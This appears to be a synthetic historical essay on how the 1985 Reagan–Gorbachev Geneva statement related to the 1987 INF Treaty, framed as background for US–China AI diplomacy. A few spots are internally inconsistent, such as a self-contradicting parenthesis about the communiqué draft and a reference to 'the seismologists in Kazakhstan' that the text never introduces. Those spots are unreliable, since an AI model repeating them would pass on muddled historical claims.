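# From the 1985 Geneva Summit Statement to the 1987 INF Treaty, and What It Implies for US–China AI Diplomacy

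## Missiles, missile defence and stalled talks before 1985

At a summit in Geneva in November 1985, US president Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". On 8 December 1987, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated the sentence in a joint statement in January 2022, but no treaty followed. Understanding why a treaty followed the first statement but not the second is useful now that US and Chinese leaders have begun to make joint statements about artificial intelligence.

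Part of the answer is that by the time Reagan and Gorbachev met in 1985, both sides had deployed intermediate-range missiles, the proposal to abolish them was four years old, and negotiating teams were already at work in Geneva.

### The missiles

The Soviet SS-20, which entered service in 1976, was a ballistic missile, a rocket that throws its warhead into a high arc. It replaced the SS-4 and SS-5, ageing liquid-fuelled missiles with a single warhead each. Crews could move the SS-20 by road and fire it at short notice, and each of its three warheads could strike a separate target. The American counterparts were the Pershing II, also a ballistic missile, and the ground-launched cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that flies low and under power all the way to its target.

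Most of the figures below come from Gellner's 1982 report to Congress, *U.S.-Soviet Negotiations to Limit Intermediate-Range Nuclear Weapons*. The SS-20's range comes from *RSD-10 Pioneer (SS-20)*, a data sheet from the think tank CSIS, and the Pershing II's from the National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight*. The SS-20's flight time is a rough figure for any ballistic missile with that range.

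| Missile | Owner | Range | Warheads | Time to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 5,000 km | 3 | about 20 minutes at full range |
| Pershing II | United States | up to 1,800 km | 1 | 5–8 or 15–20 minutes (disputed) |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | United States | about 2,400 km | 1 | about 2½ hours at full range |

The dispute over the Pershing II was partly a dispute about what to measure. According to Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, Soviet officials and Western peace movements spoke of five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. The historians trace the gap to Soviet sensors, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. On that account NATO was counting the flight and the Soviet side was counting the warning. (Gellner, no Soviet spokesman, also used the lower figure.)

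West European governments feared the SS-20 mainly because it could hit any of their capitals but could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska. If the Soviet Union attacked or threatened Western Europe alone, a US president who replied with intercontinental missiles would invite the same in return, and Europeans doubted that he would risk American cities for theirs. Strategists called this problem "decoupling". The argument for basing US missiles in Europe that could strike the Soviet Union was that they would tie the two defences together again, since Soviet leaders would answer such a strike by hitting the United States.

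But Gellner pointed out that a president would be no readier to fire a missile from Germany than one from North Dakota if both brought the same retaliation. Europeans replied that deterrence depends on the adversary's perceptions, and that visible missiles nearby deter more than missiles an ocean away. Neither position can be proved, but enough governments held the European view for it to become policy.

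Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II because, from West Germany, it could reach the western Soviet Union, perhaps almost as far as Moscow, before they had time to decide on a response. They had no similar missile a few minutes from Washington. Gorbachev later described the treaty as removing "a pistol held to our head". Gellner thought the fear of a disarming first strike exaggerated, because 108 missiles were too few and most Soviet intercontinental missile silos lay out of their range. The missiles could still have hit command centres, which was the Soviet concern. Soviet planners seem to have worried less about the cruise missile, which was slower and gave air defences time to react. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *National Security Planning Group minutes*, a summary of a White House meeting, also records the Pershing as the missile the Soviets feared.

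### Deploy and negotiate

On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers, without France, took what became known as the "dual-track" decision. They agreed to station 108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles in Europe, 572 warheads in all, and to back US talks with the Soviet Union on limiting such weapons (NATO, 1979). West Germany would take all the Pershings and 96 cruise missiles; Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands would share the rest. The ministers wanted equal limits for both sides and insisted that any limits be "adequately verifiable". They also promised to re-examine how many missiles NATO needed in light of the talks' results. Because the American missiles were still under development and deployment would not start until 1983, the Soviet government had four years to bargain them away or wait for European protesters to stop them.

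Reagan inherited the decision when he took office in 1981. In his "zero option" of 18 November 1981, he offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Time reported that the idea came from Europe. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, extended it to the SS-20s in Soviet Asia, arguing that crews could drive them west. The administration settled on it late. The CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), a memorandum dated 10 November, lists how to handle a zero outcome as one of two key issues still to be decided.

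Many people thought, with some reason, that the offer was meant to fail. By Gellner's count, the Soviet Union would have given up more than 600 existing missiles with about 1,200 warheads, in exchange for 572 American missiles that had not yet been deployed. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected inside the administration that the proposal was "not negotiable" and would look like a propaganda exercise, according to the History News Network. Thomas Graham, general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said its purpose was to make sure the negotiations failed and the deployments went ahead, in an account quoted in Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. Other officials denied this.

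The best evidence on motive is a record of a National Security Council meeting on 13 October 1981, reproduced in *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter from the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, told the meeting that the Soviets would "certainly reject" the proposal, and that whether they did or not, it would leave the United States looking like "the White Hats". Perle remembered that Weinberger had at first been wary of the idea because he feared the Soviets would accept. Weinberger may have changed his mind, but either way, the proposal's chief sponsor in the cabinet was not counting on an agreement. Reagan may have felt differently. Gassert and colleagues summarise recent scholarship as finding that he consistently wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and meant what he proposed.

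Paul Warnke, a former head of the arms control agency and no ally of Reagan's, favoured the zero option because he thought the Soviets feared the Pershings and cruise missiles enough to make large concessions to be rid of them. Barton's *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies* describes how Margaret Thatcher, whose government was to host 160 of the cruise missiles, was uneasy about the zero option from the start.

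### The talks fail, 1981–1983

Negotiations opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981 under Paul Nitze for the United States and Yuli Kvitsinsky for the Soviet Union. The two sides could not agree on what to count. Soviet officials counted nearly 1,000 medium-range missiles and aircraft on each side, including British and French forces in NATO's total, and called that a balance. The State Department counted 560 American systems and 3,825 Soviet ones. The main Soviet proposal would have reduced each side to 300 missiles and aircraft by 1990. British and French weapons would have filled most of NATO's share, leaving almost no room for new American missiles, while the Soviet Union could have kept 300 SS-20s.

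In July 1982, Nitze exceeded his instructions to try to break the deadlock. Outside Geneva, he showed Kvitsinsky a compromise in which NATO would give up the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s sharply. The deal came to nothing. By March 1983, Reagan himself was offering an interim agreement at any equal number of warheads above zero. US negotiators suggested levels between 50 and 450. Soviet negotiators rejected them all because each allowed some American missiles in Europe.

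The West German parliament approved the Pershing deployment on 22 November 1983, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The Soviet government then moved shorter-range SS-12 missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia and sent missile submarines closer to the American coast. The American deployments continued. At the end of 1984 the United States had 54 Pershing IIs and 48 cruise missiles operational in Europe, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), while the Soviet Union had at least 396 SS-20 launchers by early January 1985. The Soviet force was still much larger, but critics could no longer object that Reagan was offering to trade away missiles he did not have.

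### SDI and the ABM Treaty

Missile defence had become another obstacle by then. In a televised address on 23 March 1983, Reagan called on American scientists to find a way of intercepting ballistic missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". The speech surprised nearly everyone in his own administration, and it was unclear what the system would consist of. Reagan saw it as a way to stop relying on the threat of retaliation for safety. Soviet planners had to consider that it might tempt the United States to strike first, because a defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

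The two governments had tried to close off that possibility in 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or ABM Treaty. Each accepted a limit of two defended sites, which they cut to one in 1974, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Each also promised not to develop, test or deploy missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The reasoning was that if neither side can block retaliation, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. But the treaty did not ban research, so the two governments argued over how far SDI could go before research became forbidden development.

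### Three sets of talks

In June 1984 the Soviet government proposed talks on preventing the "militarization of outer space". In a paper sent to the Senate while it was considering the finished treaty, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credited the Soviet return to negotiations to allied steadfastness over the deployments. The agency could be expected to tell the Senate this, and it may be partly right. But the Soviets had proposed to discuss only space, and Nitze read the proposal at the time as an attempt to stop SDI. George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, agreed to discuss space but widened the subject to include ballistic missiles, arguing that they pass through space too.

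Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met in Geneva on 7 and 8 January 1985 and agreed to open negotiations on 12 March. Each country would send one delegation divided into three groups, for strategic (intercontinental) arms, intermediate-range arms, and defence and space. Their joint statement, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, linked the three by providing for "all the questions considered and resolved in their interrelationship", a formula that mattered a good deal later. Reagan had instructed Shultz to keep intermediate-range and strategic arms separate and to protect SDI. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that Shultz maintained at the meeting that nobody could verify a ban on research in any case.

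So each side left with its own interpretation. By May, The Press (1985), a New Zealand newspaper, was reporting the Soviet one, which was that there would be no cuts in nuclear arms until the United States accepted curbs on space-weapons research. Soviet officials later called this demand to settle everything together or not at all "the package". They may have held to it less firmly than they suggested. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recorded that, in informal conversations during the first round, Soviet negotiators indicated that they would carry out a separate intermediate-range agreement if it was on their terms.

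### Promises and proof

The January text was a declaratory statement that set out a shared intention but created no legal duty, so neither government could hold the other to its own reading. The Geneva statement of November 1985 was also declaratory. In it, the two sides promised not to seek military superiority but set no numerical limit, deadline or procedure (American Presidency Project, *Joint Soviet-United States Statement on the Summit Meeting in Geneva*, 1985).

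A treaty takes longer to make than a summit statement and is harder to leave. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the president can ratify a treaty. SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, never received that consent. The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May 1988, and it came into force on 1 June, when Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the instruments of ratification. The two sides then had three years to destroy the missiles. The United States still left the treaty in August 2019, after giving six months' notice in February.

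A treaty obligation is of little use if the other side can cheat undetected, and in 1985 there were two ways to check compliance. Governments could use national technical means, which were their own satellites and sensors and did not require the other side's permission, or they could agree to on-site inspection and send people into each other's bases and factories. Satellites were adequate for counting fixed missile silos. The SS-20 was harder to count because crews could move and reload the launcher, and satellites could not count spare missiles stored indoors. The Soviet side had the same difficulty with cruise missiles, which were smaller and just as mobile.

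Soviet governments had long refused inspectors, whom they regarded as spies. In 1946 they turned down an American plan to put nuclear materials under an international authority with inspection powers. Reagan was still citing that refusal in a radio address in April 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). In 1955 Nikita Khrushchev rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for mutual flights over each other's territory. In 1963 the two countries banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, after failing to agree on how many yearly inspections an underground ban would need. The ABM Treaty relied on national technical means alone. The freeze on missiles in Europe that Soviet negotiators proposed in April 1985, a month after Gorbachev took office, did the same. When American negotiators tried to discuss verification in the round that ended on 16 July, the Soviet side rebuffed them.

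## The Geneva joint statement of November 1985

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985, the first meeting between a US president and a Soviet leader in six years. They signed no arms agreement but issued a five-page joint statement covering thirteen subjects, from nuclear war to sport on television. Its best-known sentence, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", was already more than three years old.

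### Reagan's sentence

Reagan said publicly in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner treats this as part of a change in the administration's language under pressure from the anti-nuclear movement. That spring, administration officials began making their case at American colleges, to civic groups and on talk shows. The protests in Western Europe worried the White House more, and Reagan and his vice president, George Bush, travelled there to defend their nuclear policies. Reagan repeated the sentence in his 1984 State of the Union address, according to the Council for Livable World's *Reagan on Nuclear War*, which quotes it slightly differently. Between the two speeches, the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks, so Reagan's 1982 statement had not been enough to keep the talks going.

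### What each side wanted from a joint text

According to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute, Gorbachev came to Geneva hoping that Reagan would reaffirm SALT II and return to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which would in effect have ended SDI. American officials expected this. On 4 November Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that the overriding Soviet aim was to stop SDI. In his memorandum, now in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron November 1985 (4)*, he warned that even new "principles" for preventing nuclear war would be a means to that end. Yet the Americans supplied the summit's best-known principle. This was perhaps safe because Reagan's sentence mentioned no weapon or treaty that Soviet officials could use against SDI.

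The Soviets also wanted to prepare a communiqué in advance, and the Americans did not. On 11 November a Soviet diplomat gave the State Department a ten-page draft. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, listed three possible responses: telling the Soviets that an overall document was unlikely, exchanging proposed wording, or sitting on the draft, which he recommended. (There was no agreed draft of a final statement, though the National Security Archive writes that there was no draft.) Reagan later told Gorbachev that he had disliked watching a fellow leader read out a "pre-cooked document" at an economic summit. He wanted any text from Geneva to present the meeting as part of a continuing process.

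### Two days of argument over SDI

SDI dominated the arms discussions. On the first afternoon, according to the National Security Archive's summaries of the American records, Reagan argued that the world needed a defence in case a madman got hold of nuclear weapons. He promised that the United States would never use SDI to launch a first strike. Gorbachev replied that if the Americans built SDI, there would be no cuts in strategic weapons and the Soviet Union would respond with something simpler and more effective.

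The two men then talked alone by the fire in a pool house beside the lake. They discussed halving their strategic weapons, but Gorbachev would not separate the cut from limits on defences. Reagan did not think defences were part of the arms race, so he saw no reason to include them in the negotiations. Gorbachev conceded that, on a human level, he could understand why the idea of strategic defence "had captivated the President's imagination".

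The next morning Reagan proposed that whichever country developed a working defence should share it. *Cold War*, an extract from Shultz's memoirs, describes the leaders interrupting each other until Reagan made a passionate speech against keeping the peace by threatening to "wipe each other out". After a long silence Gorbachev said that he disagreed but could see that Reagan meant it. Shultz thought that Gorbachev must have realised then that he could not talk the president out of SDI. Shultz was not a neutral witness, since he served under Reagan, but the National Security Archive reaches much the same conclusion. It says Gorbachev learned that SDI came from Reagan's horror of nuclear war, and probably not from the needs of the arms industry.

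Gorbachev may have handled the issue of space weapons badly. Reagan had offered to share the technology and open the laboratories, and Matlock thought Gorbachev made a "strategic error" by not pressing him for a written commitment. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Gorbachev had become "unreasonably fixated" on the issue.

Reagan and Gorbachev also argued about human rights. In a private session Reagan raised human rights in the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev answered by citing discrimination and unemployment in the United States. Gorbachev also hinted that the Americans could help him get out of Afghanistan, where Soviet troops had been fighting since 1979. Shultz noticed the opening, but by his account no one else on the American side took it up.

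### The last night

When the final formal session began on the afternoon of 20 November, the leaders had not yet decided whether to issue a statement. Reagan read out a paragraph on the arms talks he hoped they could adopt. It called for 50% cuts to equal ceilings, a separate interim agreement on land-based intermediate-range missiles as a step towards abolishing them, and verification measures in every agreement. Gorbachev said he could accept the 50% cuts as a first step, provided neither side opened an arms race in space. According to the American record, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War*, he added that if there was nothing to report, it was better to say so. He thought a list of minor agreements would look worse than nothing. He suggested that the foreign ministers work on the problem.

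After Reagan had left, Shultz got Gorbachev to agree, in front of Soviet officials, to several points for the joint statement, including the 50% reductions, a possible interim INF agreement and further meetings. Rozanne Ridgway, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, then led the American drafters, who included Perle and Robert Linhard, an air force colonel on the National Security Council staff. She negotiated through the night with Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry, according to the Office of the Historian's *122. Editorial Note*.

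Talks on the joint statement nearly broke down over air travel. Soviet officials told Ridgway that there would be no cultural agreement unless the Americans accepted their terms for resuming flights between the two countries. She left the room and telephoned Shultz, who was at dinner with both leaders. Shultz accused Georgi Korniyenko, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, of obstructing what Gorbachev had already approved. An interpreter heard Gorbachev tell Korniyenko, "We don't go back on our agreements." The drafters started again at midnight and finished at about six in the morning.

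Linhard kept the drafts, which are now in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Summit Records* (2026). In one typed version, the two sides would have based their relations on the premise that nuclear war is "inadmissible", that no one can win it and that it "must never be unleashed". Someone wrote Reagan's sentence over this by hand. A scrawled heading seems to describe the page as an American attempt to work from the Soviet text. The page also has a paragraph on the arms talks that appears elsewhere in the folder, labelled "Soviet proposal".

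Most likely, Soviet drafters proposed the idea and American drafters put it in Reagan's words. Shultz likewise recalled the sentence as coming "right out of an earlier Reagan speech". The handwriting is unsigned, and the Office of the Historian found no formal record of the night's negotiation, so some doubt remains about who suggested the change and how the other side reacted.

The Supreme Soviet, the USSR's parliament, still used the Soviet wording on 27 November, when it praised the leaders' understanding that nuclear war "must never be unleashed" and could have no winners (translated in the Joint Publications Research Service's *Worldwide Report*, 1985). This is close to the joint statement's "must never be fought", but "unleashed" applies mainly to whoever starts a war, while "fought" also covers the side that fires back.

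### What they promised

The statement's sentence about nuclear war required neither government to do anything. A government can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still keep thousands of warheads to deter one, as the United States and the Soviet Union both did. A commentary from the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, supports having more governments endorse the sentence but calls it "trivial" if taken literally.

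The leaders next stressed the importance of preventing any war between them, "whether nuclear or conventional", and promised not to seek military superiority. In the Soviet text, this pledge was followed by a promise not to infringe on each other's "legitimate security interests" in some other way. The drafters removed that second promise, which Soviet officials could easily have used against SDI. The pledge that remained was hard to use against anything because nobody in Geneva defined superiority.

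The leaders agreed to accelerate the arms negotiations and pursue the aims that Shultz and Gromyko had set in January. These included preventing an arms race in space, so each side could keep claiming that the agreed aims supported its position on SDI. The leaders also called for early progress where there was "common ground" and gave two examples.

One was the principle of 50% reductions in nuclear arms, "appropriately applied". Those two words concealed a disagreement. When Perle had suggested the American sentence about equal ceilings on comparable categories, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov replied that 50% meant nothing until the two sides agreed what it applied to. They never settled this in Geneva, and the final text left out the equal ceilings.

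The other was "the idea of an interim INF agreement". "Interim" meant that the two sides might limit their missiles before deciding whether to abolish them. Perle had asked for a "separate" agreement leading to total elimination. Bessmertnykh objected that the American sentence covered only land-based missiles and so ignored British and French ones. A later draft kept the word "separate", but the final text dropped it and endorsed only the idea of an agreement. Even so, Shultz took the clause as "the first sign" that INF might be singled out for special treatment.

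On 29 October 1985, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the White House in a paper that Soviet officials were no longer tying an INF agreement to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), though they still tied cuts in strategic weapons to it. Gorbachev was less clear in Geneva. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the third plenary meeting, he agreed to a separate INF agreement and to deep cuts on condition that the United States did not develop a strategic defence. The joint statement left open whether that condition applied to both the INF agreement and the deep cuts.

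The two sides promised to agree on "effective measures" for verification during the negotiations. Reagan's paragraph would have had them write such measures into every agreement. The version they adopted is closer to the Soviet draft, and it mentions neither on-site inspection nor national technical means. In July the Soviets had refused to discuss verification, so the promise was still an advance, but a Soviet negotiator could have kept it by offering very little.

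Three more promises concerned the risk of war and the conduct of diplomacy:

- **Stockholm talks.** At a conference in Stockholm, European and North American states were negotiating measures to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely. The leaders called for an "early and successful completion".
- **Risk reduction centres.** Experts would study setting up centres to reduce nuclear risk, an idea that Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted in Washington. One draft placed the study within the context of resolving the issues in the Geneva arms talks. The final text said only that the experts would take those talks into account, which made it easier to finish the work separately.
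- **Meetings.** The foreign ministers would meet regularly, Gorbachev would visit the United States and Reagan would visit the Soviet Union. Reagan had expected the visits in 1986 and 1987, but the statement gave no dates.

An intermediate draft had also committed both leaders to "concrete results in arms control negotiations". The sentence did not survive the night.

### What had become of the promises by December 1987

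| Commitment in the Geneva statement | Position by the end of December 1987 |
|---|---|
| A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought | Nothing to carry out; both leaders continued to quote it |
| Not to seek military superiority | No agreed definition or test; both sides still modernising their strategic forces |
| 50% reductions in nuclear arms | No treaty; a joint draft with some agreed passages |
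| An interim INF agreement | No interim agreement, because the INF Treaty of 8 December went further and abolished the missiles |
| Effective verification measures | In place for the INF Treaty, with on-site inspection; unfinished for strategic arms |
| Prevention of an arms race in space | No agreement; the dispute over SDI continued |
| Early completion of the Stockholm talks | An accord in September 1986 |
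| A study of risk reduction centres | An agreement to create them, signed in September 1987; centres not yet open |
| Regular meetings of foreign ministers | Frequent meetings between Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, Gromyko's successor |
| Gorbachev's visit to the United States | December 1987, about a year later than Reagan had expected |
| Reagan's visit to the Soviet Union | Still to come, in May and June 1988 |

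The two governments made the most progress on meetings and on measures that did not affect their arsenals. The main exception was the INF clause, which was followed by the INF Treaty in 1987. The principle of 50% cuts in nuclear arms made slower progress, even though it included a specific figure. The Office of the Historian's *243. Editorial Note* records that on 10 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev were still instructing their negotiators to build on it. The strategic arms treaty, START, was not signed until 1991.

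The pledge not to seek military superiority seems to have restrained neither government, and each could describe its own programme as keeping up with the other's. In November 1986 the United States exceeded the SALT II limits by deploying its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles. American officials expected the Soviet Union to begin testing at least three new intercontinental missiles within three years.

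### Two accounts at home

Both leaders were cautious when they presented the statement in Geneva on 21 November. Gorbachev said they had failed to solve the most important problems of the arms race. In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1985), Reagan said the "real report card" would not come in for months or even years. Offstage, when Shultz praised the give and take behind the text, Korniyenko answered, "Yes, and we did all the giving."

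That evening Reagan spoke to Congress. He reported the 50% cuts, the interim INF accord and the risk reduction centres, and defended SDI at length (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, 1985). He went a little beyond the agreed text, saying he hoped the interim accord would lead to the complete elimination of the missiles and promising "tough verification". He did not quote the nuclear-war sentence.

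In Moscow, the understanding on nuclear war came first. The Supreme Soviet called it "extremely important" and gave "fundamental significance" to the pledge not to seek military superiority. Gorbachev had failed to get what he wanted on SALT II and the ABM Treaty. The National Security Archive notes that on his return he repeatedly stressed the anti-war language and played down the dispute over SDI. But Volodymyr Shcherbitskiy, the Ukrainian party leader, told the same session that there was no real possibility of an understanding on SDI for the time being. He also expected the Americans to keep seeking superiority, although Reagan had promised less than a week earlier that they would not.

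So Reagan could show at home that he had kept SDI and started work on reductions, while Gorbachev could show that the American president had renounced nuclear war and superiority. Looking back in 2012, William Martin, a former official on Reagan's National Security Council staff, considered the plan to cooperate on fusion energy "the only tangible product agreed upon", according to ITER's history *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*. ITER is the fusion project that grew out of that plan.

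### Reagan's finding of May 1986

Six months after the summit, Reagan concluded that the Soviet Union had not followed up constructively on the commitment to build on common ground, including in the work towards an interim INF agreement. His finding appears in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which covers Soviet compliance with arms agreements.

The finding is useful evidence but not impartial. Reagan reached it while deciding to stop observing the SALT limits, and when he announced that decision on 27 May, he gave Soviet violations of existing agreements as his main reason. Gorbachev had also taken some initiative, publishing a programme in January for eliminating nuclear weapons by 2000. Still, if the Geneva statement alone had set the INF negotiations moving, Reagan, who had agreed to it, should have noticed some movement by May, but he saw none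 he thought worth acknowledging.

### The sentence or the negotiations?

Some later advocates give the sentence much of the credit for what followed. The European Leadership Network's *What is the Reagan-Gorbachev Formula?* says that the Geneva statement containing it "paved the way" for the INF Treaty and START, and calls it a valuable confidence-building measure. This view has some support. Shultz recalled that both leaders cited the sentence "again and again" in later meetings, and they reaffirmed it in Moscow in 1988, after the INF Treaty, in a statement reproduced by Alpha History. The sentence also gave Gorbachev something to show for a summit at which he had lost the argument over SDI. That may have made it easier for him to keep talking to Reagan, though this is hard to prove.

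But the sentence applied to all nuclear weapons, including the strategic missiles that were most likely to destroy both countries. If a shared fear of nuclear war had been enough to produce a treaty, those missiles should have been at least as easy to cut as the missiles in Europe, yet a treaty to cut them took nearly four years longer.

The rival explanation is that the practical parts of the statement led to the treaty. The leaders had named INF as an area for early progress, and the foreign ministers' meetings gave them a way to settle questions on which their negotiators in Geneva were stuck. Gorbachev signed the treaty on the visit he had agreed to make. This explanation fits the record better, but it has a similar weakness. The statement also had a clause on strategic arms, and the same ministers and leaders discussed them, but no strategic arms treaty had followed by the end of 1987.

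In 1985 the INF and strategic arms negotiations differed in how closely they were tied to SDI. Soviet officials were already showing some willingness to settle INF separately from SDI, but none to do so for strategic arms. The Geneva statement did not oblige them to keep INF separate, and at Reykjavik in October 1986 Gorbachev put it back into a package with strategic arms and SDI. ADST, an association that collects American diplomats' oral histories, attributes the eventual treaty to NATO's unity and to Gorbachev's realisation that global zero was better than facing the Pershings. The meetings agreed in Geneva gave him occasions to act on that judgement once he had reached it.

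## What changed inside the Soviet Union, 1985–1987

In July 1985 Soviet negotiators in Geneva refused to discuss verification. Fourteen months later their government agreed to let foreign officers enter Soviet territory within 36 hours of a request and inspect troops on exercise. Gorbachev made this change with the help of new appointees, but he also relied heavily on the General Staff, the military's planning body, whose officers had been rethinking nuclear war for more than a decade.

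### New people

Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party in March 1985. In July he moved Gromyko, foreign minister for 28 years, to the largely ceremonial post of head of state and replaced him with Eduard Shevardnadze, the party leader in Georgia. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, argues that this led him to rely on his officials' views and leave negotiators abroad more room to use their judgement.

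Two other allies worked closer to Gorbachev. Alexander Yakovlev, a former ambassador to Canada, ran the party's propaganda department. He later wrote the memorandum that helped persuade Gorbachev to separate the INF talks from strategic arms and SDI in February 1987. Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign-policy aide early in 1986, kept a diary that historians now rely on heavily.

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff since 1984, was not a reformer like them, but he directed the drafting of Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons and announced in Stockholm that the Soviet Union would accept inspectors. He was useful to Gorbachev because other officers could hardly accuse him of being soft on the Americans.

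### What the General Staff already believed

Soviet war plans for Europe assumed that armies would advance 150 kilometres a day. Studies by a General Staff research institute in 1968 and 1972 found that armies on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, conclude that by the mid-1970s the planners no longer thought a nuclear war in Europe was winnable. They could not say so openly, because party doctrine held that socialism would win any war with capitalism, and official exercises had to end in victory.

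If this is right, Soviet planners learned nothing new from the 1985 sentence on nuclear war, but it let their political leaders say publicly what the planners had believed for years. The General Staff's archives are still closed, so the evidence comes from interviews with retired officers and from the files of the Soviet Union's former allies. This makes it hard to know how widely officers outside the planning staff shared the planners' view.

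### How the government agreed its arms positions

Before Gorbachev, a few men could make a major decision about missiles. Vitaly Kataev, an official in the party's defence-industry department, told American interviewers after the Cold War that the defence minister and the party secretaries responsible for defence had decided among themselves to deploy the SS-20. He said that they took no expert advice and that the design bureaus and factories pushed hard for the deployment.

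Negotiating positions went through a committee that officials called "the Five". It brought together the foreign ministry, the defence ministry, the KGB, the commission that oversaw the arms industry and the party's Central Committee. Specialists from these bodies drafted a position, their chiefs agreed on it in the Five, and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, gave final approval. Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry, chaired the Five under Gorbachev.

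This procedure gave the military, which also controlled most of the technical information, a say before any proposal reached the Politburo. A foreign minister who wanted to offer inspections had to win over the people whose bases the inspectors would visit. Gorbachev kept the committee but did not always wait for it. He sometimes let a subordinate go ahead without a formal decision, as he did with the seismologists in Kazakhstan.

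Gorbachev also took advice from scientists. Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist, had accompanied him to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet space research institute, argued that the Soviet Union should not copy SDI, since it could defeat it with much cheaper countermeasures. Gorbachev told the Politburo in March 1986 to stop being afraid of SDI, but he took almost another year to act on that advice.

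### What the military cost

Gorbachev believed that the arms race was wrecking the Soviet economy. Even officials in Moscow were unsure how much it cost, because the state set weapons prices that did not reflect production costs. The official defence budget for 1985 was about 19 billion roubles, which left out most spending on weapons and research. In May 1989 Gorbachev published a more realistic total of 77.3 billion roubles for 1989.

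In the mid-1980s the CIA estimated that defence took 15 to 17% of Soviet national output, compared with about 6% in the United States. It counted Soviet weapons and troops and then worked out what they cost in roubles. In 1976 it had roughly doubled its estimate of the defence share, from 6–8% to 11–13%, because it had learned that Soviet factories were much less efficient at making weapons than its analysts had assumed, not because it had discovered a larger army.

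Economists disputed the CIA's figures. Franklyn Holzman argued that the agency overstated Soviet defence spending and its growth. Others, including Anders Åslund, thought it overstated the size of the Soviet economy, and therefore that defence took a larger share of it than official American estimates suggested. On nearly any of these estimates, the Soviet Union devoted at least twice as large a share of its output to defence as the United States did, and its economy was much smaller and growing more slowly.

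The burden of military spending helps explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, but it explains less well why he did so through the INF Treaty. Most of the money went on conventional forces, so abolishing some missiles would save little, and destroying them would itself cost money. His predecessors had carried a similar burden and kept building weapons. Gorbachev seems to have hoped for larger savings later, once relations with the West had improved. Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country could not revive unless it was freed from the arms race, and that Gorbachev had recognised that nobody would attack it even if it disarmed completely.

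Velikhov rejected the view, held by some, that SDI caused the strain. In *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he called it "complete nonsense" and told Spencer that the Soviet Union had spent almost nothing in response to SDI. He had helped design that cheap response, so he had a reason to think it had worked.

### A plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000

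On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that all countries eliminate their nuclear weapons by the end of the century. He had sent Reagan the details the day before:

- **First stage, lasting five to eight years.** The United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic weapons and remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe.
- **Second stage, from 1990.** Britain, France and China would join by freezing their arsenals. All nuclear powers would give up their tactical weapons, meaning those for use on the battlefield, and stop testing.
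- **Third stage, from 1995.** They would destroy whatever remained.

The plan depended on a ban on space weapons, so SDI remained an obstacle. But Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection, in addition to national technical means, to verify that governments destroyed their weapons. He had said nothing so definite in Geneva two months earlier.

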